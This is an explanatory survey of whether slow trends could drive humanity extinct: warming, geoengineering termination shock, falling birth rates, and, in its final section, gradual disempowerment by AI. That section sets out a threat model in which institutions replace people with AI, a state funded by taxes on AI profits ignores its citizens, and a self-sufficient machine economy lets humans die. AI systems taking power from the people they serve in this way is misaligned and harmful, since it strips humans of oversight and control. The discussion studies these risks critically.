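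The framework does not estimate deaths or the chance of extinction. Carbon dioxide passed the boundary of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s, and the world's population has since grown from about 5 billion to more than 8 billion. This shows that people can live for decades beyond a boundary, but it does not prove that the present level is safe, because much of the harm is delayed. The number of boundaries crossed has risen partly because researchers have learned to measure more of the nine, including chemical pollution, for which they had no figure in 2009.

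The 2026 assessment asks whether climate models overestimate how well plants and soils will keep absorbing carbon dioxide as heat, drought and fire damage them. This bears directly on premise 3 because, if the models do, each tonne people emit will cause more warming than the one before.

### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

Kemp and his co-authors argue that scientists have neglected the worst that climate change could do. They ask whether it could cause worldwide collapse "or even eventual human extinction", and call the subject "dangerously underexplored". They cite analyses which found that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) discuss warming of at least 3°C less often than its likelihood would justify. They think this is partly because the Paris goals draw research toward 1.5 and 2°C, climate scientists dislike sounding dramatic, and it is hard to study how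 one disaster leads to another.

Much of their case depends on uncertainty about how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause. The best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 3°C, but they report an 18 percent chance that it would cause more than 4.5°C. They also cite a simulation in which low clouds over the oceans suddenly break up, adding about 8°C. The breakup required about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, nearly three times the present level and far more than current policies would produce by 2100.

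*Climate Endgame* proposes a research agenda and gives no probability of extinction. Kemp and colleagues define "extreme" climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, and 3°C is within the range of warming that Climate Action Tracker projects under current policies. They want the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic outcomes.

In October 2022, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that researchers should study such outcomes, but denied that the field had neglected them. About half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC impact reports were of the highest-emission scenarios, which many experts now consider implausible. Kemp and colleagues had used a scenario with heavy coal use and no climate policy to project that about 2 billion people would live in extreme heat by 2070, compared with 30 million today.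 For a more plausible high scenario, with 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming, Burgess and colleagues cited losses of roughly 2 to 15 percent of world economic output in 2100. They expected most countries to be much richer by then despite these losses.

They also warn that fear of catastrophe has itself caused harm. Predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilizations in several countries. In 2021, Sri Lanka's government abruptly banned synthetic fertilizer because it was worried about pollution, and the ban helped cause a farming crisis.

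Kemp and colleagues replied that counting scenarios does not measure how much research there is on catastrophe, because a scenario describes only emissions. A study can assume enormous emissions and still examine nothing worse than lower crop yields. They seem to be right, since plenty of researchers have modelled a very hot world but few have studied how societies might fail in one. The critics are more convincing about the 2 billion figure, which depends on emissions that now look unlikely. Their economic estimates do not settle much, because a model of average output is a poor guide to wars or failed states.

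Later work has not closed the gap. *Planetary Solvency*, published in January 2025 by Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries with scientists at the University of Exeter, links warming of 3°C or more by 2050 to over 4 billion deaths, which would leave about half of humanity alive. The death figure is a threshold on a scale for rating risks, and the projections above show much slower warming.

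### How far each route goes

Kemp and colleagues think the main causes of death would be famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases spread by insects. They add that a hotter climate could make another catastrophe harder to survive.

Heat kills directly when the air is so hot and humid that sweat no longer cools the body. The IPCC estimates that half to three-quarters of people could face life-threatening heat and humidity by 2100. Many would survive by staying indoors or working at night, but a power cut during a severe heat wave could kill enormous numbers of people. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that warming of 11 to 12°C would at times make outdoor heat unsurvivable in the places where most people now live. That is about four times the warming expected under current policies, and it would still leave colder regions habitable.

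Famine would reach further, because food prices are global. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four largest maize-producing regions, which estimated the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production at 7 percent with 2°C of warming and 86 percent with 4°C. If each year is independent, a 7 percent yearly chance means about a 50 percent chance of at least one such loss in a decade. Such losses would be a disaster for poor people who buy their food. But a tenth of the maize is a small part of the world's food, much of the crop feeds animals, and farmers can move or change crops over several decades. Famine would be least likely to reach communities that grow their own food in places that stay cool and wet enough.

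The evidence linking climate to conflict is mixed. Kemp and colleagues call the relationship complicated and describe warming as a possible risk factor, especially where ethnic groups are already fighting. Their maps show extreme heat overlapping with unstable states. The worst outcome would be nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors in the Southern Hemisphere. Insect-borne diseases would spread into newly warm areas, but the insects cannot live everywhere people can.

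Climate change played a part in all five major mass extinctions, and Kemp and colleagues write that by the end of this century, carbon emissions may pass the thresholds that triggered some of them. But these extinctions usually took thousands of years or more, and some species survived. Humans can eat many different foods and already live in deserts and on Arctic coasts, so they do not seem especially likely to die out early.

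Warming could pose the greatest risk of extinction in combination with another disaster. Damage that a stable society could manage might be fatal for people already struggling to recover from a nuclear war or an engineered disease. The survivors would have to farm in an unfamiliar climate without imported seed or weather forecasts. In the layered model of extinction, warming would raise *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, but nobody has worked out by how much. Large farming societies have existed only in the fairly stable climate of the past 12,000 years. Before that, hunter-gatherers survived several ice ages, which suggests that an unstable climate is a greater threat to the recovery of civilization than to the survival of the species.

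### Whether clean energy will correct the trend

Solar power is the best reason to doubt premise 4 as it applies to energy use. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that electricity from new large solar plants cost about 46 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about 4 cents in 2024. Over the same period, the price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage to about $115, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. People who install solar panels today often do so to save money, so the kind of small, self-interested choices that once raised emissions can now reduce them.

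Expected warming has fallen too. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, common projections for 2100 under existing policies were around 3.5°C, compared with 2.7 or 2.8°C now. The routes to extinction above all depend on very high warming, which has become less likely. But Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years. UNEP lowered its current-policy projection from 3.1 to 2.8°C in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), but 0.1°C of that drop came from a change of method, according to the abstract. UNEP's projection under countries' pledges was then 2.3 to 2.5°C and has since gone back up to 2.6°C.

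Rising demand is a large part of the problem. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean sources met all the growth in the world's electricity use in 2025, but this only stops fossil-fuel generation from growing. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, and most of the rest still comes from burning fuel in engines, furnaces and boilers. Fossil-fuel emissions rose by roughly 0.4 to 1.1 percent in 2025.

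Data centres add to electricity demand, but so far they are a small part of the total. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that they had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030. The projected increase of 530 terawatt-hours is slightly more than the growth in solar generation in 2024 alone, which the think tank Ember put at 474. The projection came before much of the recent AI boom, so it may be too low. Data centres also tend to cluster in a few places and run day and night, which gives local power companies a reason to build gas plants that will last for decades.

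Climate policy has not kept up with clean energy technology. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their yearly emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Climate Action Tracker says global emissions could be about to peak, but that the United States, Canada and New Zealand are reversing their climate policies. One of the four conditions for self-correction is that a country can act without losing out to rivals, and cheap solar power makes this easier. Warming clearly fails another condition, reversibility, because carbon dioxide stays in the air after emissions stop. Even a successful transition would therefore come too late to prevent some lasting damage, but it could still prevent the extreme warming that extinction would probably require.

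### Termination shock

Governments that cut emissions too slowly may be tempted to cool the planet directly. The most widely discussed method is spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere from aircraft. It would probably work quickly. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, its sulphur cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two.

The particles fall out of the air within a couple of years, but the carbon dioxide remains, so somebody would have to keep spraying for as long as its level stayed high, perhaps for centuries. If the spraying stopped suddenly, most of the warming it had hidden would return within a decade or two, which researchers call termination shock.

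Suppose governments used spraying to offset 1°C of warming and then kept emitting at today's rate for 50 years. By UNEP's rule, that would add another 1°C, which they could offset by spraying more. Temperatures would not rise, so governments would lose one of the main reasons to cut emissions. If the spraying then failed, about 2°C of warming could arrive in the time it now takes the world to warm by a quarter to half a degree, leaving farmers and ecosystems far less time to adapt.

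Each year, continuing to spray would look safer than stopping, and further emissions would make stopping more dangerous. Kemp and colleagues conclude that solar geoengineering might improve the most likely outcome while making the worst outcomes worse than those of the warming it offsets.

Termination is avoidable in ordinary circumstances. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that several countries could keep spare equipment and restart the spraying within months, and that a gradual phase-out over decades would cause no shock. Their argument assumes that someone can still fly the planes. In 2013 Seth Baum and two colleagues described a "double catastrophe", in which a war or pandemic ends the spraying and rapid warming then hits the survivors. This would closely follow the accumulative path. But the survivors would face roughly the temperatures that the emissions would have caused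 without any spraying, and those in cooler regions could probably still grow food.

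## Whether falling birth rates and changing ways of life could end the species

Falling birth rates could end the human species without a war, famine or other disaster. If each generation has too few children to replace itself, the population shrinks, and if that never changes, it eventually reaches zero. None of the other trends would cause extinction just by continuing, so premise 5 of the drift argument is easiest to defend for falling birth rates. Premise 4 is much harder to defend, because every society on Earth would have to keep having small families for about a thousand years.

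### How far fertility has fallen

Demographers measure fertility by the number of children the average woman would have in her lifetime at current birth rates. Where few children die, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay the same size. That is one child to replace each parent, plus a little more because slightly more boys than girls are born and some children die before they can become parents.

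World fertility fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 (Chamie, 2025, *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?*) to 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 now (United Nations, 2024, *World Population Prospects 2024*). Fertility is below 2.1 in 131 countries and areas, which have 68 percent of the world's people, according to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*. It is below 1.4 in nearly a fifth of all countries, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain.

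The world's population is still growing because large earlier generations are now having children. The United Nations expects it to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. Chamie, a former director of the UN's population division, reports a projected fertility rate of 1.8 births per woman for 2100.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the decline is further along than that. In an August 2026 paper, which Aris (2026) describes in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, they estimate that the world needs about 2.2 children per woman to maintain its population, because more children die in poor countries, and conclude that humanity is probably already below that rate. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, about thirty years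 earlier than the UN does. In recent data from 37 countries, births were 9.3 percent below the UN's projections.

According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), fertility has dropped most outside the rich world and among women with little money or schooling. This pattern is hard to explain by the usual causes, such as rising incomes or women's careers. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They also note that children come in whole numbers, so small changes in behaviour have large effects. If half of all women have one child fewer, a fertility rate of 1.8 children per woman drops to 1.3.

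In *After the Spike*, a book about depopulation, Spears and Geruso (2025) compare two imaginary societies to show how ordinary such a decline would look.

| Number of children | Share of adults in a shrinking society | Share of adults in a stable society |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 percent | 10 percent |
| One | 21 percent | 17 percent |
| Two | 43 percent | 45 percent |
| Three | 13 percent | 19 percent |
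| Four | 4 percent | 9 percent |

A society that averages 1.6 children per couple would lose about a quarter of its people every generation, yet Spears and Geruso doubt that anybody at a park or a school could tell it apart from a society that averages 2. Low fertility fits premise 2 better than anything in warfare or energy, because a couple who stop at one child have done nothing wrong and harmed nobody.

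### A thousand years to reach ten thousand people

If fertility stays at 1.4, each generation is 1.4 ÷ 2.1, or about two-thirds, the size of the one before. Eight billion people become 5.3 billion, then 3.6 billion, then 2.4 billion. After *n* generations the population is:

8 billion × (2/3)^n

It reaches 10,000 after about 34 generations. With 30 years to a generation, that takes roughly 1,000 years. The result depends heavily on the fertility rate:

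| Children per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Time for 8 billion people to become 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (about South Korea's rate) | 38 percent | 420 years |
| 1.2 | 57 percent | 730 years |
| 1.4 | 67 percent | 1,000 years |
| 1.6 | 76 percent | 1,500 years |
| 1.8 (the UN's projection for 2100) | 86 percent | 2,600 years |

If only ten thousand people remained, they might be too few and scattered to recover. If they kept having 1.4 children per woman, the last person would die roughly 700 years later.

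These calculations start with a world already at the lower rate, so a real decline would begin later. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) followed the UN's projections to 2100, then moved every country's fertility by 3 percent every five years until it reached a chosen level. With a final level of 1.4, the world would have 1 billion people in 2370, about as many as in 1800. With 1.2, it would reach 1 billion in 2340 and half that 40 years later. They warn that their method isn't designed for very small populations.

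By one estimate, there is a 90 percent chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2250 and in 2300. Demographers therefore take a long decline seriously, but even 2300 is less than a third of the way through the thousand-year period.

Spears and Geruso's best evidence that fertility will not recover by itself comes from 26 countries where women have averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lifetimes. The average has not returned to replacement level in any of them. Still, they think something else would end the decline before humanity dwindled to its last two people. The population might become too small to survive a catastrophe, or a loss of wealth and freedom might push birth rates back up.

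The record of those 26 countries covers only a generation or two, so it is good evidence against a quick recovery but very weak evidence about the year 2800. Karpf objects in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* that small families today do not stop later generations from choosing larger ones, whereas every tonne of carbon makes the climate harder to deal with. Spears and Geruso calculate that each decade of delay would leave the eventual stable population 8 percent smaller, which is a real loss but not an irreversible one.

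### Whether 2.1 children would be enough

Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, estimate that avoiding extinction requires about 2.7 children per woman. Their figure allows for chance, since a woman who would have two children on average may have none, or may have two sons. These variations cancel out in a country of millions, but a tiny group can die out after one unlucky generation.

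The figure of 2.7 depends on several assumptions:

- The model follows the descendants of a single woman.
- The number of children varies randomly around the average (a Poisson distribution), so when the average is two, about 14 percent of women have none.
- Boys and girls are equally likely and nobody dies young, so replacement fertility in the model is exactly 2.
- Generations do not overlap and the average never changes.
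- Nobody joins from outside, so the line ends if a generation is all male or all female.

With an average of 2.1 children, 94 of 100 simulated lines died out within 20 generations, and none of those 94 ever reached ten people. Cuaresma and colleagues describe extinction as certain below an average of 2.7 children, but that is hard to reconcile with the other six lines, which kept growing steadily.

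The result also depends heavily on each line starting with one woman. If 100 women each started a line with an independent 6 percent chance of lasting, the chance that every line would fail would be 0.94 to the power of 100, or about 0.2 percent. For a country of millions, it is effectively zero. Cuaresma and colleagues accept that large populations face no immediate danger of extinction. Their result would matter at the end of a long decline, when a return to 2.1 children per woman might come too late for a few isolated families.

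### Hanson's argument from cultural drift

A decline lasting a thousand years needs an explanation of why nobody would stop it. The economist Robin Hanson offers one in *Our Big Oops*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He calls a behaviour maladaptive if the groups that practise it tend to die out, whether or not it makes people happy. His argument runs as follows:

1. Cultures evolve somewhat as species do. People copy one another, and groups with harmful norms lose ground to their neighbours.
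2. This selection has weakened. Three hundred years ago, war, famine and disease often destroyed cultures, but health, wealth and peace now keep almost all of them alive.
3. There are fewer and larger cultures. Hundreds of thousands of separate peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites.
4. Norms change quickly. The economy doubles in less than 20 years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with a group's survival.
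5. Norms therefore drift in maladaptive directions, with very little to remove the bad ones. Hanson thinks low fertility is the most plausible example.

He exempts technology and business, where one person or company can try something new and others can copy it if it works. A norm about family size is harder to test that way, because people who break it alone face social penalties.

Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop, but he does not predict extinction. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish in North America and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), would take over within a few centuries. Then they too would become rich and peaceful, and their norms would start to drift, so the decline of one civilization and its replacement by another might happen repeatedly.

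Hanson's argument gives a good reason to doubt that harm will correct itself. In the past, when a culture made a mistake, a neighbour that hadn't made it would take its place, even if no one noticed the mistake. Differences in birth rates still replace cultures this way, but over centuries. But Hanson measures neither selection nor drift in his post, and the timing doesn't fit very well either. Spears and Geruso note that French fertility fell fast in the 1700s, when by his account the world still had plenty of variety and harsh selection. French fertility is also now more than twice South Korea's, so a shared elite culture hasn't made countries alike.

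Some of the changes behind smaller families are improvements that few people would want to undo. Chamie reports that deaths of children under five fell from 132 to 36 per 1,000 births over fifty years, so parents no longer need to have many children to be fairly sure that some will survive.

### Gee's biological case

Henry Gee expects a collapse for biological reasons as well as social ones. In his Scientific American article *Humans Are Doomed to Go Extinct*, he notes that humanity has less genetic variation than a few troops of wild chimpanzees, because the human population was once very small. A species with little variation is less likely to have members who can resist a new disease. But humans multiplied to 8 billion despite this handicap, so it can't explain why they should now decline. Low variation would matter more in a population that was already small.

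His second concern is falling fertility, which he attributes to economic pressure, later childbearing, the emancipation of women (which he welcomes) and possibly pollution and the stress of city life. Fertility is below replacement in most countries, but births still outnumber deaths in most of them, contrary to his claim that births are now well below deaths in most countries.

Gee considers the most insidious threat to be "extinction debt", in which a species that has lost much of its habitat may survive for many generations after its extinction has become unavoidable. In 1994 the ecologist David Tilman and colleagues showed how this could happen in a model where species compete for patches of land. The strongest competitors were the slowest to colonize new patches, so when enough patches disappeared, they could no longer replace the local populations they were losing, even though they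 were still common. Gee thinks humans may be in the same position, since they dominate nearly the whole planet and take 25 to 40 percent of what its plants produce.

The comparison is weak. The species in Tilman's model died out because they spread poorly, while humans have reached almost every habitat on Earth and can turn forest or desert into farmland. Gee also gives no date or size for the extinction debt, so no one can test whether it exists. If it does, though, premise 4 is already true.

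### Whether sperm counts are falling

Gee also states that human sperm quality has declined massively in recent decades. If men were losing the ability to have children, choosing larger families would not help, and even the Amish might be affected.

The main evidence comes from the epidemiologist Hagai Levine and colleagues, who combined results from earlier studies. In 2017 they reported that sperm concentration among men in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand had fallen by about half between 1973 and 2011. In 2022 they added data from other regions and more recent years, and found that the average concentration had fallen from about 101 million to 49 million sperm per millilitre by 2018. Since 2000 it had fallen faster, by about 2.6 percent a year.

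More recent studies have not found the same decline. In 2025 Scott Lundy and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic combined US studies going back to 1970, covering nearly 12,000 men, and found stable sperm concentrations among fertile men. A 2024 study of 6,758 men who applied to be sperm donors in Denmark found no fall in concentration between 2017 and 2022, although the share of sperm that swam well dropped after 2019.

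Neither result refutes Levine, because men known to be fertile are a poor group for studying infertility and five years is a short time. But Levine's comparison has problems too. Laboratories in the 1970s counted sperm by different methods, and the men who agree to give samples may not resemble those who refuse. In 2021 Marion Boulicault and colleagues argued that average counts may vary a good deal between times and places without affecting men's health or fertility.

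How much a real decline would matter depends on how many sperm a man needs to conceive a child. A 1998 study of Danish couples trying to conceive found that their chances improved with sperm concentration up to about 40 million per millilitre, but not beyond that. Levine's latest average is only slightly higher. If it kept falling by 2.6 percent a year, in about 40 years it would pass 16 million, which is near the bottom of the range found among recent fathers. Many couples would then struggle to conceive.

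So far, however, choice explains low birth rates much better than biology. Spears and Geruso report that young women at a hospital in a poor part of India told researchers they wanted about 1.9 children. Haredi women in Israel breathe the same air as their secular neighbours but have more than six children on average.

### Whether high-fertility groups would take over

The main reply to the argument is that groups with many children will eventually make up most of the world's population. The Amish number about 400,000, and Hanson says that such groups have been doubling every 20 years. At that rate, 400,000 people would grow to 8 billion in about 286 years, or a little more than 14 doublings.

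If everyone else has 1.4 children per woman from now on, the growing group would outnumber the rest after about 205 years, and the world's population would never fall below roughly 900 million. Even if the group grew more slowly, at 1 percent a year, it would reach 8 billion in about 1,000 years, by which time everyone else would have shrunk to 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the children stay. A group's growth in each generation is roughly:

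(children per woman ÷ 2.1) × share of children who keep the group's way of life

A group with six children per woman grows as long as more than 35 percent of the children stay. That threshold rises to 70 percent with three children per woman and 84 percent with 2.5. By most estimates, about 85 percent of Amish children join the church as adults, which is currently well above the share the Amish need to keep growing.

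Other groups have lost their high fertility quickly. Women in Quebec, most of them Catholic, averaged about four children in the late 1950s and about 1.4 by the late 1980s. Spears and colleagues cite research that found fertility falling in essentially every population studied, including all 16 subgroups of Indian women it compared. The Amish and the Haredim also rely on the societies around them for markets, medicine and defence. If they became the majority, they would have to provide these themselves, which might change how they live.

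Fertility may also pass from parents to children without any religious community. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, cite studies of twins and families suggesting that genes explain 20 to 40 percent of the differences in how many children people have within a modern population. They replaced the UN's assumption that fertility settles around a long-term average with an equation from evolutionary biology:

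Change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, *h²* is the share of the variation that genes explain (assumed to be 0.3), and *θ* is the average number of children in the family a child comes from. *θ* is always larger than *f* when family sizes vary, because big families contribute more children and childless people contribute none. With the random distribution assumed here, it is exactly one larger. If *f* is 1.8, the average child comes from a family of 2.8 children, and fertility rises by 0.3 × 1, to 2.1, in one generation.

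When Collins and Page put this into the UN's model, projected world fertility for 2095–2100 rose from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and projected population in 2100 rose from 11.3 to 12.4 billion. They found less than a 5 percent chance that the population would stabilize this century.

That projection now looks too high, since the UN's current figure of 2.25 is already almost as low as the level projected for the end of the century. The equation may still be right, but heritability describes differences between people who live in the same conditions, and a change in conditions can raise or lower everybody's fertility at once. Height is highly heritable, for example, yet average heights rose a great deal in the 20th century as people ate better. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, one of the pair agreed it was fair to ask whether fertility would rebound above replacement, and called for more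 research on how culture and inheritance interact.

Direct comparisons of parents and children also suggest a fairly weak link between their family sizes. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that each additional sibling is associated with about 4 percent higher fertility. If people with one sibling have 1.8 children on average, people with five siblings would have about 2.1. Growing up in a large family evidently doesn't lead most people to have one unless they also belong to a community that expects it.

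Even if people inherit family-size preferences only weakly, fertility might eventually recover. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by the demographer Martin Kolk and colleagues in which people inherit a preference for large or small families but can also copy the lifestyles around them. When a new small-family lifestyle appears, it spreads fast and fertility falls. People who resist it then have more children, and their preferences gradually become dominant. Low fertility lasts only if new small-family lifestyles keep appearing that the descendants of these resisters have not learned to resist. Rapidly changing societies might well keep producing such lifestyles for a century or two, but they seem less likely to do so for a thousand years and reach every isolated group.

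Israel is another reason to doubt that falling birth rates could end the species. It is a rich, modern country with a fertility rate of nearly 3, well above replacement. The Haredim explain only part of this, because secular Jewish women there also have about two children on average. Even one group of modest size that stayed above replacement would prevent extinction from low fertility.

### Policy, longer lives and reproductive technology

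Governments have had little success raising birth rates. Singapore has committed nearly 7 billion Singapore dollars to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, Aris reports, but its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the decade to 2025. South Korea's rate has risen for two years running, but only to about 0.8. Chamie concludes that such policies may raise fertility slightly, but that once the rate has fallen to 1.5 or less, it tends to stay low.

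Coercion has raised birth rates briefly and done terrible harm. Romania banned most abortions in 1966, and fertility almost doubled the next year, to about 3.7 children per woman. It then fell back towards its old level as people found ways around the ban, and thousands of women died from illegal abortions.

Low fertility could also make itself harder to reverse. Demographers have suggested a "low fertility trap", in which people who grow up among small families come to want small families themselves. Ageing might add to this by leaving fewer workers to support more pensioners, which could make young couples feel even less able to afford children. Spears and colleagues calculate that if fertility settled at 1.2 and people still retired at 65, there would eventually be 1.5 older adults for every adult of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019.

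Longer lives would barely slow the decline. When Spears and colleagues raised life expectancy in their projections from 100 to 120 years, the results hardly changed. People's lives would overlap longer with those of their great-grandchildren, but each generation would still be smaller than the one before. Longer lives would help only if women could also have children much later and chose to have more.

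Reproductive technology can help people who want children but can't have them. Doctors can already inject a single sperm into an egg, which would help if sperm counts collapsed. In 2016 Japanese researchers turned skin cells from mice into eggs that produced healthy pups, and a similar method in humans could remove the age limit on motherhood. Artificial wombs might one day spare women pregnancy. Spears and Geruso doubt that such inventions would end depopulation by themselves, and they are probably right, because couples who stop at one child are usually more concerned about raising a second than about the pregnancy. A desperate government could use artificial wombs to produce children without parents, but people or machines would still have to raise them.

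Even so, low fertility meets more of the four conditions for self-correction than warming does. The signal comes early, and the harm is largely reversible while there are enough young adults to have children. But no party is yet able to act, because nobody has found a humane policy that returns a country to 2.1 births per woman and keeps it there. Governments have several centuries to look for one.

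### A smaller population facing other dangers

At 1.4 children per woman, the world's population would take a thousand years to fall to 10,000. Over the same period, a constant yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent from all other causes would add up to a 63 percent chance of extinction. Unless these other risks are very low, they would probably cause extinction before low birth rates could.

The decline could make some of those risks worse. Fewer people would produce fewer new ideas and a smaller economy, leaving less to spend on protection from pandemics or asteroids. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against this kind of stagnation. If young people kept moving to cities, the first places to empty would be villages and islands, where people would be most likely to survive a global disaster. But a smaller population would also burn less fuel, need less farmland, and be able to live on stored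 food for longer.

Population decline would not make extinction much more likely for a long time. Spears and colleagues project that, with a fertility rate of 1.2, there would still be a billion people in 2340, spread over several continents. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave 100,000 survivors, compared with 800,000 if it killed the same share of people today.

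## Whether handing decisions to machines could end in extinction

People who had handed most of their decisions to machines might be unable to change course even if they wanted to, whereas a shrinking population can still decide to have more children. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. Its argument is probably the best modern case for premise 4 of the drift argument, that nothing reverses the changes in time. It only partly supports premise 5, because people can lose their influence and go on living.

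### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, companies and cultures give people at least roughly what they want for two reasons. People control them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and these institutions also depend on people. An employer needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a film studio needs an audience. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war that had depended on millions of soldiers and munitions workers. This dependence is easy to overlook because no large institution has ever been able to do without people.

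AI could remove it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions replace people with AI, one task at a time, because AI does the work better or more cheaply.
2. The less an institution needs people, the less its leaders lose by treating them badly.
3. Deliberate control weakens too. Shoppers without wages have little influence on companies, and voters cannot easily judge a government whose systems they don't understand.
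4. Institutions already profit from some things that harm people, such as addictive products, and AI makes them better at it.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and have no way to regain that ability.

This can happen without anyone wanting it. A company that kept its human staff would lose customers to cheaper rivals, so replacing each worker with a machine looks sensible to the manager who decides it, as premise 2 requires.

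However, dependence cannot be the whole explanation. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners and on people too disabled to work, whom no employer or army needs. But most of these people can vote, and nearly every worker expects to grow old or has elderly relatives. Nobody knows how generous a state would be if hardly anyone worked.

### The economy, culture and the state

Work provides a little over half of the world's income, and most people have no other large source. Companies produce food and houses because people have wages to spend on them. If AI did nearly all the work, spending would shift to whoever owned the machines, and companies might mostly sell to one another. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people might get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, or they might become too poor to meet their basic needs.

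Harmful ideas have always been limited by the damage they do to their followers. An idea that killed everyone who held it died with them, and one that left its followers too sick to work lost ground to others. If AI systems write most of what people read and also exchange ideas with one another, that limit disappears. A movement hostile to human survival could keep spreading after its human followers were dead. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly sceptical set of notes on the paper, accepts this point but adds that people would still choose what to watch and read, and that they have strong instincts not to die.

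States depend on people more directly, because somebody has to collect taxes and carry out orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building. A machine would refuse such an order only if somebody had designed it to. AI could also draft laws that legislators could not understand without its help, even though they would remain formally in charge.

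### A state that lives on AI profits

The feedback among the three is easiest to see in a state funded mostly by taxes on AI companies. Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year and raises $80 billion of it by taxing workers' wages and purchases. If half the workers went on strike for a year, it would lose about $40 billion. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Taxes on workers bring in only $10 billion, and taxes on AI profits supply the rest. The same strike would now cost the government $5 billion. People can still vote, but between elections they have lost most of their power to pressure the government.

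Then a legislator proposes that a person must approve every large decision an AI system makes. Twenty years earlier, this law would have protected the jobs whose taxes funded the government. Ministers now oppose it because it threatens taxes from AI companies, the government's main source of income. Such a law becomes harder to pass each year as these companies grow and spend more on lobbying. Voters who might object get their news and much of their conversation from systems the companies run, and they live on government payments that the companies' taxes fund.

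The nearest real examples are states with large oil revenues. The governments of Kuwait and Qatar get most of their money from oil and gas, and their citizens pay no income tax and have limited political power. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, has remained one. The comparison suggests that a state can more easily ignore its citizens if it doesn't need their taxes, but that strong institutions can prevent this. It gives little reason to expect mass death, because Kuwaitis and Qataris are among the richest people in the world and their rulers evidently find it worthwhile to keep them content. A state run by AI might have less reason to do so, because it might not need the human soldiers and officials that an oil state still needs.

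### Industries that no longer need humans

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the loss of influence and the loss of life as separate outcomes. People might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any say over civilization's direction. Depending on machines does not necessarily cause even this loss of influence, since people control many of the things they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, so their conclusion does not require extinction. They add only that people with too little influence might be unable to feed or protect themselves.

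In *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) explains how extinction might come about. He expects companies to automate one industry after another until the automated industries can meet all of each other's needs. Mines would provide metal for factories, factories would build robots and power plants, and the robots would work in the mines. This "machine economy" would not need people as workers or customers. It could keep growing while farms and hospitals closed, and people would die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some mixture of these.

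Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and trucks did their work more cheaply and farmers stopped breeding them. Horses survived because some people liked having them around, and Critch worries that too few powerful people will feel that way about humans. He expects 1 to 10 percent of people to accept machines replacing humanity, and to gain power by doing so until machines replace them too. He calls this attitude "successionism" and estimates, from talking to hundreds of colleagues, that at least 1 percent and perhaps as many as 10 percent of AI developers share it.

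That is an informal impression, and saying in conversation that humanity deserves to be replaced is very different from letting one's own family starve. A commenter on Critch's post objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. If so, the difficult part would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming, and AI could help with that. Critch proposes building up industries that serve only humans, such as healthcare and farming, so that large companies have a financial interest in keeping people alive. Another commenter asked how people would protect these industries once they had no power, and Critch admitted that people would have to keep some power.

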